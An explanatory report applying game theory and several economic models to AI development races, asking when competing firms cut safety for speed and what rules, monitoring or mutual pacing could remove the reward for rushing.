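# Whether Technology Races Without Leveling Institutions Cause Harm, and What Would Level Them

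## What the claim says and the terms it needs

A technology race is a competition in which arriving before rivals brings a reward beyond the value of the thing built. Companies race to market, laboratories race to publish, and governments race for weapons. Many of these races do good, since people get useful things sooner and often cheaper. The worry is that when several actors compete to deploy a powerful technology first, each may take risks that none would take alone, even if all of them mean well. On this view, the remedy has to come from a law, body or shared rule that removes the reward for rushing, because no competitor can supply it alone without falling behind.

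AI is the main present case. In March 2023 more than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed an open letter warning of an "out-of-control race" and asking for a six-month pause on the most powerful models. Less than two years later, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, several companies were in a breakneck race for the market. Ethics Unwrapped attributes this to incentives, which sometimes overwhelm moral constraints, and quotes the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson: "Arms races without restriction generally do not end well." That may be right, but it leaves open which races end badly, what sort of restriction would help, and why decent people would go along. The claim is easier to test if these questions are taken separately.

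### The four links

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, set out the argument for AI companies while all three worked at OpenAI. It carries over to other technologies with little change, and it comes apart into four links:

1. Being first pays.
2. Care takes time.
3. Much of the harm falls on others.
4. Nothing takes away the gain from haste.

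First-mover advantage is the extra market share, power or credit that goes to whoever deploys first. A company that arrives early can patent its discoveries or keep them secret, make it hard for users to switch, and secure scarce hardware, data and researchers before anyone else does. Companies have the same reason to hurry in a race with no finish line, where they must stay ahead month after month, especially when the gap is small. But first-mover advantage does not always exist. Latecomers can copy the leader's research, watch what customers want and wait until the regulations are clearer, and some economists hold that these benefits often outweigh those of going first. When they do, companies have little reason to race. Askell and colleagues concede that the advantage may not exist and offer their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases.

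Developing technology carefully takes money and time. A careful company tests its system, studies how people might misuse it, and waits for the evidence before releasing it. It may also accept a worse product, such as a self-driving car with a lower top speed, or give up a lucrative one, such as a kind of face recognition that threatens civil liberties. Safety work can also speed up development by catching faults early. This step of the argument requires only that an extra hour of safety work speeds up development less than an extra hour spent on something else.

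An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one whose choice caused it. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault. The fault endangered the people in the cars, but also pedestrians and other drivers, who had bought nothing. A manufacturer has less reason to prevent harm to strangers than to fix problems its customers will notice and pay to avoid. Externalities also distinguish a harmful race from an ordinary price war, in which the companies would all prefer higher prices but the public benefits from lower ones. If a company bore all the harm caused by its haste, it would have enough reason to slow down, at least if it judged the danger correctly.

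The remaining condition is that an effective counterweight is missing. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they generally do not compete by cutting safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability law and market pressure have made established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. If so, the drug industry supports the claim. The prize, the cost of care and the danger to others are all present, but so is an effective counterweight, and the harm mostly does not occur. In a footnote, they allow that building a strong lead may not be the best strategy in such races, or that some unidentified factor may make skimping on safety unattractive. In either case, the institutions would not be the reason drugs are safe. The drug industry alone cannot show which explanation is right, because drugs would be safe under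 any of them.

Stronger evidence against the claim would be a field where competitors kept their standards up even though speed brought a real reward, care took time or money, outsiders were in danger and there were no effective rules. If strict rules arrived in a field and behavior did not change, that would count against the proposed remedy.

### Two firms

Suppose two firms are building the same kind of system. Each must choose to be careful or fast without knowing what the other will choose. The table gives the value of each outcome to the two firms, with Firm A's number first; higher is better.

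| | Firm B is careful | Firm B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Firm A is fast** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Firm B is careful, Firm A gets 3 by being careful and 5 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by being fast. Speed is the better choice either way, so A does not have to guess what B will do. B faces the same numbers and reasons the same way. Both go fast and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful.

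This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tried out on two colleagues at the Rand Corporation in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) covers its later history at length. The same reasoning applies to any payoffs in the order T > R > P > S (here 5 > 3 > 1 > 0), where T is the temptation of being the only fast firm, R is the reward of joint care, P is the result of joint haste, and S is what the lone careful firm gets. Taking turns at winning would not help the firms in this example either, since alternating between 5 and 0 averages 2.5, less than the 3 from joint care.

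"Both fast" is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing only its own choice. A firm that slowed down by itself would fall from 1 to 0, so the outcome can last even though nobody likes it. "Both careful" is not an equilibrium, because a firm that sped up by itself would rise from 3 to 5.

The firms in the example need not be greedy. The numbers stand for whatever the firms care about, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people who each rationally pursue their goals, whatever those are, may achieve less of them than if they had not. Competitors in a real race usually want both a safe outcome for everyone and a win for themselves. Good intentions can even make things worse, because a firm that trusts itself with the technology more than it trusts its rival will see losing as bad for the public as well as for its shareholders, and may hurry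 for that reason. Askell and colleagues mention the extreme case, in which a company releases a system it considers worse than no system at all because it expects its rival's to be even worse.

Good intentions can still change what a firm does if they are strong enough. Suppose a firm cared about the harm its haste does to strangers, and counted that harm as a loss of more than 2 points. Its payoff for being the only fast firm would drop from 5 to below 3, and it would no longer want to speed past a careful rival. The defensible version of the claim is therefore that good intentions fail when they are weaker than the incentive to rush. Askell and colleagues mostly treat companies as pure profit-seekers to study a worst case. They do not find this picture plausible, and they warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

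The example simplifies in other ways too. Real firms choose among many degrees of care. They may cut corners without realizing it, and they often cannot tell whether a rival is keeping its word. They also deal with each other repeatedly, so they can build trust and retaliate. An example with only one round therefore probably makes the situation look more hopeless than it is.

### The assurance game

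The game changes if the only fast firm gets 2 instead of 5, perhaps because buyers are wary of a rushed product, and the other payoffs stay the same. A now does better by being careful if B is careful (3 against 2), but still does better by being fast if B is fast (1 against 0). There are two equilibria, one with both firms careful and one with both fast, and each firm would be careful if it trusted the other to be.

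Sen (1967), in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, called this kind of situation the assurance problem. He contrasted it with the isolation paradox, which is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. The two-player assurance game is also called the stag hunt. Sen was writing about how much a society should save, but the distinction applies to other problems too. Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, explains the difference for large groups. In the isolation paradox, the only equilibrium is for everyone to defect. In the assurance problem, universal cooperation is also an equilibrium, but doubt about the others is enough to undo it, because cooperating is a player's best choice only if all the others cooperate.

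A little algebra shows how much trust two firms would need. Let *p* be the probability, in A's estimation, that B will be careful.

- In the assurance game, being careful is worth 3*p* to A on average, and being fast is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Care wins when 3*p* > *p* + 1, which means when *p* is above one half.
- In the original game, being careful is still worth 3*p*, but being fast is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 1. That is larger than 3*p* for every possible *p*.

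In the original game, then, A would go fast even if it were certain that B would be careful. The gain from going fast is *p* + 1, so becoming more confident that B will be careful, with nothing else changed, increases A's temptation to go fast.

The two games therefore call for different remedies. Firms in an assurance game need good evidence about each other, which might come from published test results, inspections, or a promise that would be embarrassing to break. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same evidence doesn't help until somebody changes the payoffs. With the numbers above, a penalty of more than 2 on any firm that goes fast would make care the better choice whatever its rival did. A more modest measure would cut only the payoff for being the lone fast firm, from 5 to below 3. That would turn the dilemma into an assurance game, where trust can lead both firms to take care. Hammond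 thinks a utilitarian should want this conversion.

Askell and colleagues also point out that any change that solves the prisoner's dilemma solves the stag hunt, but only some changes that solve the stag hunt solve the prisoner's dilemma. So people who mistake a prisoner's dilemma for a stag hunt will hold meetings and sign pledges that don't stop the race, while people who make the opposite mistake will write rules that work but are heavier than necessary. Askell and colleagues leave open whether AI companies face a collective action problem at all, and how bad it would be if they did.

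### Where the phrases come from

The idea of a "race to the bottom", in which rivals lower their standards in response to one another until all are worse off, grew out of an argument about American corporate law. Writers often credit the phrase to Justice Louis Brandeis, but in *Dissent of Justice Louis Brandeis* (1933), from a case about a Florida tax on chain stores, he wrote, "The race was one not of diligence but of laxity."

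Brandeis described a race like the one in the two-firm example, but between state legislatures. For much of the nineteenth century, states capped business corporations' capital and restricted their activities. New Jersey then loosened its rules, and companies went there for their charters. New York revised its own law in 1890, 1892 and 1901. In 1892 its governor approved a special charter for General Electric, reasoning that the company would otherwise get one from New Jersey. Brandeis thought the leading industrial states gave up the old limits because holding on to them alone seemed futile, not because they had changed their minds about them.

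In 1974 the legal scholar William Cary revived the charge, accusing Delaware of favoring corporate managers to keep its income from charters. He proposed that Congress set federal standards. The legal scholar William Magnuson describes two camps, one holding that competition between states makes law progressively worse and the other that it produces a "race to the top", in which states improve their laws. "Race to the bottom" has therefore long named a disputed hypothesis, and applying the phrase to a new technology does not prove that the process is happening there.

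"Level playing field" is a younger phrase. The earliest figurative use in The Phrase Finder's *Level playing field* is from January 1977, when a lobbyist for American bankers said his members had no problem competing with savings banks if everyone started from a level playing field. The trade economist Alan Deardorff, in *Origins of Terms in International Economics*, also finds the phrase first in banking, around the deregulation of 1980, and then in writing on international trade from 1982. Tokas (2024), in *The concept of the level playing field in International Economic Law*, instead says that poorer countries introduced the metaphor to trade law to complain about richer countries' farm subsidies. The dated examples suggest the phrase came from banking, though Tokas may well be right about who first raised the complaint in trade negotiations.

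The meaning of "level playing field" has also shifted. In the traditional view of trade that Tokas describes, the field was level if every merchant had an equal chance to profit from differences between countries, including lax regulation. Developed countries now mostly use the phrase to mean similar regulatory burdens. Tokas traces their efforts to level these burdens back to American attempts to write labor standards into trade rules to prevent a race to the bottom. He finds no universally accepted definition of the phrase.

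Similar burdens are not enough to solve the problem here. The two firms in the example already compete on a level field, with the same options, payoffs and rules, and both still go fast. The imbalance that matters is between being careful and being fast. This report therefore uses "leveling factor" to mean anything that removes enough of the advantage of unsafe speed that a careful competitor does not lose by being careful. This is a working definition, not an established term in economics or law. A leveling institution is a lasting body, law or shared rule that does this.

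## Why a prize for being first favors speed over safety

The two-firm example simply assumed a payoff of 5 for going fast. Several researchers have tried to derive the temptation to go fast from choices a racing company controls, such as how many precautions it takes or how it uses its computers. Three of their models concern AI, though the oldest would fit any technology with a large reward for finishing first. The models work out what would happen under certain assumptions and are not based on observations of real companies, so anyone who doubts an assumption has reason to doubt the result.

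### Trading safety for a better chance of winning

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* (2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

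A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity toward its rivals. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

The maximum capability *µ* determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution raises a team's score by only 1, so if *µ* is 10, doing so usually won't close the gap in ability between teams. If *µ* is close to 0, cutting corners decides the race, and in equilibrium nobody takes any precautions.

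Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams have chosen the same safety level *s*, and one of them considers lowering it by a small amount *ε*.

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* to the team and letting a rival win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*. The expected gain is therefore *εse*/*µ*.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by *ε*. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*.

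The gain from cutting safety exceeds the loss whenever *s* is above *µ*/(*en*), so teams keep cutting until safety falls to that level, or stay at complete safety if *µ* is at least *en*. More enmity makes winning more valuable, so teams give up more safety for it. Adding teams also reduces safety. Each team becomes less likely to win, so it has less to lose from making its own victory dangerous, while cutting corners improves its chances as much as before.

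Armstrong and colleagues next let each team know its own capability but not the others'. Weak teams then take risks to compensate. In equilibrium, a team of capability *c* sets its safety at *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap between the two best teams, *Δ*, matters. To overtake the leader, the runner-up would have to set its safety more than *Δ* below the leader's. It has no reason to do so if winning at that level of safety is worth no more to it than letting the leader win. This holds as long as the leader's safety is no higher than *Δ*/*e*, so the leader chooses that level. When the two best teams are almost equally capable, *Δ* is close to 0 and the winner takes almost no precautions.

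The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when *µ* = 2:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The risk is higher when teams know where they stand in the race. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is right behind it, can take risks when they help it most. Without that knowledge, it has to choose one level of safety for every situation it might be in.

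Ignorance is always the safest of the three cases in this model, but either of the other two can be the most dangerous. With two teams, *µ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the probability of disaster is 56 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if everyone knows everything. Extra teams can also make the race safer. With *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, if each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to be the best of five.

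Much of this depends on the rule that the highest score always wins, however small the lead. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops that rule. In its model, two countries face the same choice between safety and performance, but a better score only improves a country's chance of winning. Countries that learn they are far apart then compete less, while those that learn they are close cut safety drastically. Making capabilities public is riskier than keeping them private only when a small lead nearly guarantees a win. For research that depends heavily on luck, openness would be the safer policy.

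Not knowing rivals' abilities also carries a danger that the original model leaves out, because its teams know the range of abilities their rivals might have and never assume the worst. The Americans who built the atomic bomb did not know how far Germany had got, and Emery-Xu and colleagues count this uncertainty among the reasons the Americans put speed ahead of caution. In 1947, Newsweek quoted Albert Einstein as saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

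### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives each competitor a budget, which *Racing to the precipice* does not, so its model can show what happens when a company gets more money or a new competitor takes a share of the industry's resources. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves its chance of finishing first, while spending on safety delays AGI but lowers the risk of "doom", the paper's term for an existential catastrophe. The first firm to succeed gets an enormous reward, but doom hurts every firm, whoever caused it.

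The first result is that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed and a smaller share into safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Rivals give a firm more reason to hurry because it may lose the reward altogether, whereas a firm without rivals would only collect it later. Because the pool stays the same size, the extra danger comes entirely from how the firms divide their resources between speed and safety.

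Firms may race even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Suppose, for illustration, that safe AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it, that a catastrophe costs every firm 20, and that AGI has a 40 percent chance of causing one. Even a firm certain to win would expect a payoff of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2. A firm with no rivals would not build AGI, because its payoff from not building would be 0.

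Now suppose four other firms are going ahead anyway. A firm that stays out still faces the catastrophe, so it expects −0.4 × 20, or −8. If it joins and has a one-in-five chance of winning, it expects 0.2 × 6 − 8, or −6.8, which is bad but better than staying out. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that firms in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

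Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI until the market reaches a critical size. Above that size, they expect to lose but race anyway. In a separate model with a similar logic, from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a failure would harm every player equally no matter who deployed the system, so the harm cancels out when a player compares deploying with waiting.

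The cancellation depends on two assumptions. The first is that the race would continue much as before if one firm left. That is plausible for a minor competitor in a crowded field, but much less so for a leader whose departure would delay AGI by years. The second is that causing a catastrophe is no worse for a firm than suffering one. A firm whose managers would feel responsible, or whose owners would have to pay for the damage, has a reason to stay out that the calculation omits.

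The result could explain why the heads of some AI companies warn publicly about catastrophe while investing billions of dollars in the technology. They may also sincerely want regulation, since a rule that binds everyone would relieve the pressure on each of them. But executives might also behave this way because they are confident that their own company can build AGI safely, or because they hope that rules will burden smaller rivals more. Their behavior is therefore weak evidence that the industry has passed the critical size.

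Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer on average, but the effect on risk depends on how many firms are competing. When there are few, more resources make AGI less likely to end in catastrophe, because firms can do more safety work alongside their work on capabilities. Above a critical number of firms, more resources make catastrophe more likely. A limit on computer chips could therefore reduce the risk in an industry with many firms and increase it in one with few.

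These results all follow from assuming that whatever a firm spends on safety, it cannot spend on speed. The tradeoff would be weaker if safety work also prevented costly mistakes, which Askell and colleagues thought it sometimes did. The results also assume that firms share a fixed pool of resources. A new AI company may instead bring its own investors and chips, so that total resources rise with the number of firms.

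### Separating the contest from the shared danger

A company in a race has two separate reasons to go too fast. It wants to take the prize from its rivals, and it bears only part of the danger it creates. These are the first and third links in the argument by Askell and colleagues. The distinction matters for remedies because a rule that made companies pay for harm would leave the prize in place. Gan (2026) tries to measure the two separately in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

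He models three companies going through what he calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company's computing power doubles every six months. Each uses 5 percent of that power for safety research, a fixed share of its choosing to make its AI more capable, and the rest to serve customers. A company that devotes a larger share to capability reaches the end of the takeoff period sooner.

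The hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. It rises as AI becomes more capable and falls as safety research builds up knowledge. A company that goes slower knows more about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months exposed to the danger of that level. With Gan's numbers, the added knowledge outweighs the added exposure, so delay helps. If the companies learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add exposure, and even a common rule would not slow them down.

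A company's payoff in the model is

*e*^(−*H*) × *e*^(−*rT*) × (*B* + *p*Π).

The first factor is the probability that no catastrophe happens, where *H* is the industry's total hazard over the period. A catastrophe at any company wipes out all of them. The second factor reduces the value of arriving late, where *T* is the month of arrival and *r* is the monthly discount rate. The last factor is a surviving company's expected value, which is a basic value *B* plus the prize Π multiplied by the company's chance *p* of winning it. Arriving early improves that chance but doesn't guarantee the prize. Three level companies each win a third of the time, while a company with a year's lead over two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time.

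Gan compares the race to a common rule that sets the same research share for all three companies, at the level that maximizes their combined payoff. Under this rule the companies arrive at the same time, so none of them gains at a rival's expense by going faster.

The difference comes down to what one more month of delay has to achieve. Under the common rule, the delay costs the companies only 0.25 percent through discounting, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the total hazard by 0.0025. A racing company requires a reduction of about 0.083, or 33 times as much. This is the sum of three amounts:

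- 0.0025 for the same discounting.
- 0.005 because its haste endangers all three companies and it counts only the danger to itself.
- 0.075 because a month's delay worsens its chance of winning the prize.

The total is *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, where *N* is the number of companies, *κ* is how strongly the contest rewards arriving early, and *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake. Each company keeps speeding up until the hazard it could avoid by waiting another month reaches this total.

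The results below come from removing the two forces one at a time. The 37-month figure comes from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates to his research share.

| | Computing power spent on research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race with both forces | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only: each company counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
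| Shared danger only: speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The contest's share of the gap between 75 and 6 percent depends on which force is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. Removing it second lowers the risk from 33 to 6 percent, which closes 39 percent. The average is about 65 percent. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the danger gives three times the weight to every private benefit of speed, including a better chance at the prize. Although the contest accounts for most of the gap on average, either force alone is enough to keep the companies spending only a few percent of their computing power on research, so attributing the risk mostly to the contest is a poor account of how the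 race works.

### What Gan assumed and what he found

Every number in the top row of that table is an input. The 75 percent and the 18 months come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a post by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that calls its own proposals tentative. Gan describes these figures as a scenario, not an estimate of the risk. He also assumed that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research, and chose the value of *κ* to produce that result.

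The strength of the contest is therefore chosen to produce the assumed speed. Discounting and the shared danger account for only 0.0075 of the 0.083 threshold, and the contest makes up the rest by construction. The model can show only how fierce the contest would have to be for AI companies to behave as Gan supposes, not whether it is that fierce. The conclusions are also sensitive to the strength chosen. With *κ* half as large and everything else unchanged, the companies spend 8 percent on research, take 29 months and face a 49 percent risk. With *κ* twice as large, they put everything except the 5 percent for safety into research, and the risk is 81 percent.

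The contest explains less of the gap when the assumed danger is smaller. When Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 percent. The contest then explains 69 percent of the gap if he removes it first and 20 percent if he removes it second, an average of 44 percent. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, the contest explains none of the gap, because discounting and the shared danger are enough to push the companies past the assumed speed.

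This matters because, as Gan notes, surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for catastrophe. He replies that the probability under full-speed development should be higher than an average over every way things might go. That is reasonable, but how much higher is unclear. Someone who thinks the danger is 10 percent even at full speed can accept the whole model and still conclude that companies would rush without any contest.

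At a research share of 0.06 percent, the common rule behind the 69 months nearly halts work on capabilities, and the companies advance mainly because their computing power keeps growing. If the rule could delay arrival by no more than a year, its best result would be a takeoff period of 30 months and a 47 percent risk. The 69 months is also not an estimate of the best pace for society, because the rule serves only the companies' combined interests. Gan leaves out what customers would gain from having better AI sooner, which would favor a shorter delay, and everything that people outside the industry would lose in a catastrophe, which would favor a longer one.

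The finding that more competitors raise the risk is more robust, because it appears in models built in different ways. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms, while Gan gives every new company its own computers. In Gan's model, the risk is 53 percent with two companies, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. If each new company also adds its own danger to the total, the companies may respond by doing less research, but the overall risk still rises in every case he calculated, from one company to five. The main exception is the case in *Racing to the precipice* where skill matters far more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own ability.

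None of the three models lets a company see a rival stop partway through the race and then stop too, as the model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) does. This restriction probably makes racing look harder to escape than it is. Fudenberg and Koh point out that the models of Armstrong and of Bueno de Mesquita and their colleagues are static, meaning that players choose only once. Gan's model covers many months, but each company keeps the same research share throughout. Two of the models do let competitors respond if one company commits in advance to more caution. According to the University of Chicago, competitors in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues should slow down too if the commitment is convincing. With Gan's numbers, competitors also slow down, but only partly.

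## When rivals slow down without being made to

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause in AI development if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh, who open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange, take it to mean that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. If so, the firms might slow down without being forced to, as long as each could see what the others were doing and respond.

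### Pacing and racing

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) works out when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1, which it can change at any time, and its capability is its total progress so far. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutional readiness, rises at a fixed speed *g* whatever the firms do. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, each unit of a firm's progress raises its own profit by *α* and lowers its rival's by a smaller amount, *β*.

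Suppose the firms start level, exactly at the threshold. They can pace, which means advancing together at speed *g*, or race at full speed forever. With a discount rate *r*, each firm's future profits, measured in years of its starting profit, are worth:

- 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)) if both pace.
- 1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *h*) if both race.

The true hazard may rise as the firms pull further ahead of safety. The effective hazard, *h*, is the constant hazard that would make racing exactly as valuable as it is under the true one. Both firms do at least as well by pacing when *h* is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the extra growth they would get from racing. If *g* = 0.5 and *α* − *β* = 0.04 per year, profits grow by 4 percent a year in a race and 2 percent under pacing. Both firms then do at least as well by pacing once *h* reaches 0.02, or roughly a 2 percent chance of disaster per year.

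But that compares two situations in which the firms move together, and an equilibrium has to survive one firm changing its mind alone. For illustration, let *α* = 0.10, *β* = 0.06 and *r* = 0.10, with a constant hazard of 0.03 above the threshold. If each firm had to choose once and stick to its choice, the payoffs would be:

| | Firm B paces | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A paces** | 12.5, 12.5 | 7.1, 16.7 |
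| **Firm A races** | 16.7, 7.1 | 11.1, 11.1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma again, so both would race.

The outcome changes because the firms in the model can keep adjusting their speed. If B sees A speed up and immediately does the same, A gets 11.1 from a joint race instead of 16.7, which is less than the 12.5 it had before. Pacing can therefore last without a contract or a regulator, because each firm expects that a sprint would only start a race.

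The result depends on how dangerous the race is:

- **Effective hazard below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), here 0.02.** Racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not. A firm that races can guarantee itself at least the payoff from a joint race whatever its rival does, and that is more than pacing pays.
- **Between 0.02 and (1 − *g*)*α*, here 0.05.** Racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- **Above 0.05.** Pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing forever is not. Even against a rival that never slows down, a leader at the threshold gains by pacing for a while.

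The upper limit is higher because a firm that slows down alone gives up its own growth and still suffers from its rival's progress. When both slow down, each at least avoids the damage the other would have done.

In the middle range, a firm cannot end a race by slowing down first. Fudenberg and Koh describe a case where a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, then resumes racing, while the rival races throughout. The leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, about 1.5 percent less than the 0.3448 it would have gotten by never slowing down. The same slowdown would have left it better off if the rival had been ready to slow down too once it caught up. Firms in this range are in something like the assurance game, where the outcome depends on what they both expect.

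Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. It lets firms that pace grow faster, which in this model strengthens the incentive to pace at least as much as the reduced danger of a race weakens it. Pacing is also easier to sustain when firms are more patient. Still, when the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing always remains an equilibrium at some levels of risk, even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

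The firms hold back only because they fear losing profits. A disaster that killed strangers and left the firms in business would add nothing to *h*, so the firms would race however bad it was. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they also cared about the losses to society. Firms in their model can also see exactly where the safety threshold is. Because AI companies can't, two that disagree about it may each think that they are pacing and the other is racing. If profits grow quickly enough, pacing is also less profitable than another form of cooperation, in which the firms take turns to sprint past the threshold and put everyone in danger.

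### Hidden progress

The threat of retaliation works only if a firm notices that its rival has sped up. AI companies develop and use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider what happens when progress stays hidden for a fixed time *L*. A firm can race unnoticed and build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival reacts. If the rival then races at full speed, the lead stays the same, and the firm that cheated earns higher profits until disaster occurs.

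With the numbers in the table, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is at most about 4.8 years. The example uses growth rates suited to a slow industry, and if every rate were ten times as high, the limit would be just under six months. Firms can sustain pacing with any lag if the hazard is above the upper limit, and cannot sustain it if the hazard is below the lower limit. The length of the lag matters only between those limits, so companies there could benefit from letting an outside evaluator track their unreleased models.

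Seeing more does not always help, though. In *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can never restart, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm fears its rival may be a type that never stops. In one of their examples, a race brings disaster within a year on average, taking the unit of time as a year, and each firm sees only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is capable of stopping. The outcome depends on how long a firm takes, on average, to learn that its rival has stopped:

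- With a delay of three years, stopping together at an agreed moment is an equilibrium, though so is racing until disaster.
- With a delay of one year, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Waiting to check that the rival has really stopped is now cheap enough to be tempting, so neither firm stops.
- With a delay of six months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a sensible rival will find out and follow soon enough.

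A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore break an agreement that worked when the parties relied on trust. The example is extreme, and I don't read the delays as forecasts, but real negotiators are also tempted to wait for proof.

### Launching early or letting a rival go first

A company also has to decide when to release what it has built. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model this choice for two firms over two periods. Each can launch immediately, or spend the first period testing and launch in the second. A launch reveals whether the product is safe, and a firm withdraws an unsafe one after a single period. A firm that launches a safe product before its rival keeps more than half the market once the rival launches, perhaps because its users' data has improved the product.

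An example with illustrative numbers shows the effect of the early launcher's market share. The whole market is worth 1 per period, and there is a 20 percent chance that the products are unsafe. The products share the same faults, so either both are safe or both are unsafe. An unsafe launch costs 4.5, which the firms split if they launch together. Testing catches every fault. The expected return from an early launch in the first period is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4.5 = −0.1, so the firms would earn more in total if both waited.

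| Share the lone early launcher keeps | Both wait | Both launch early | Lone early launcher | Firm that waits while its rival launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.24 |

At 70 percent, each firm launches early regardless of what it expects the other to do, and both end up with 0.35 instead of the 0.40 they would get if both waited. At 55 percent, each firm waits regardless of what it expects. At 60 percent, a firm's best choice is to match its rival. If the rival waits, waiting yields 0.40 and launching early yields 0.38. If the rival launches early, launching early yields 0.35 and waiting yields 0.32. This 60 percent case is an assurance game, and Choi and colleagues call the outcome in which both firms launch early a race driven by "fear of missing out".

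Competition can also make firms launch too late to maximize their combined profits. Suppose the danger is 25 percent, testing catches only three quarters of unsafe products, and a lone early launcher keeps 55 percent of the market. Each firm gets 0.19 if both launch early and 0.13 if both wait, because an early launch would show them what their tests may miss. But a firm that waits while its rival launches early gets 0.34 and leaves the rival with 0.04. Each firm therefore wants the other to go first, and neither launches early. This delay may be good for the public. Choi and colleagues find that society is best served when both firms wait if an unsafe product would do enormous harm to outsiders and the two periods count equally.

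In the general case that Choi and colleagues analyze, as the danger rises, firms typically go from launching too early to waiting too long, and then the distortion disappears because no firm would launch early anyway. Firms are more likely to launch too early when the first-mover advantage is bigger or the products are more similar. If both products are likely to be safe together, a firm expects to face a rival in the second period and has more reason to secure its market share beforehand. Besides liability for harm, Choi and colleagues therefore suggest measures such as public support for AI models that anyone can download and run, which would reduce the advantage of launching first.

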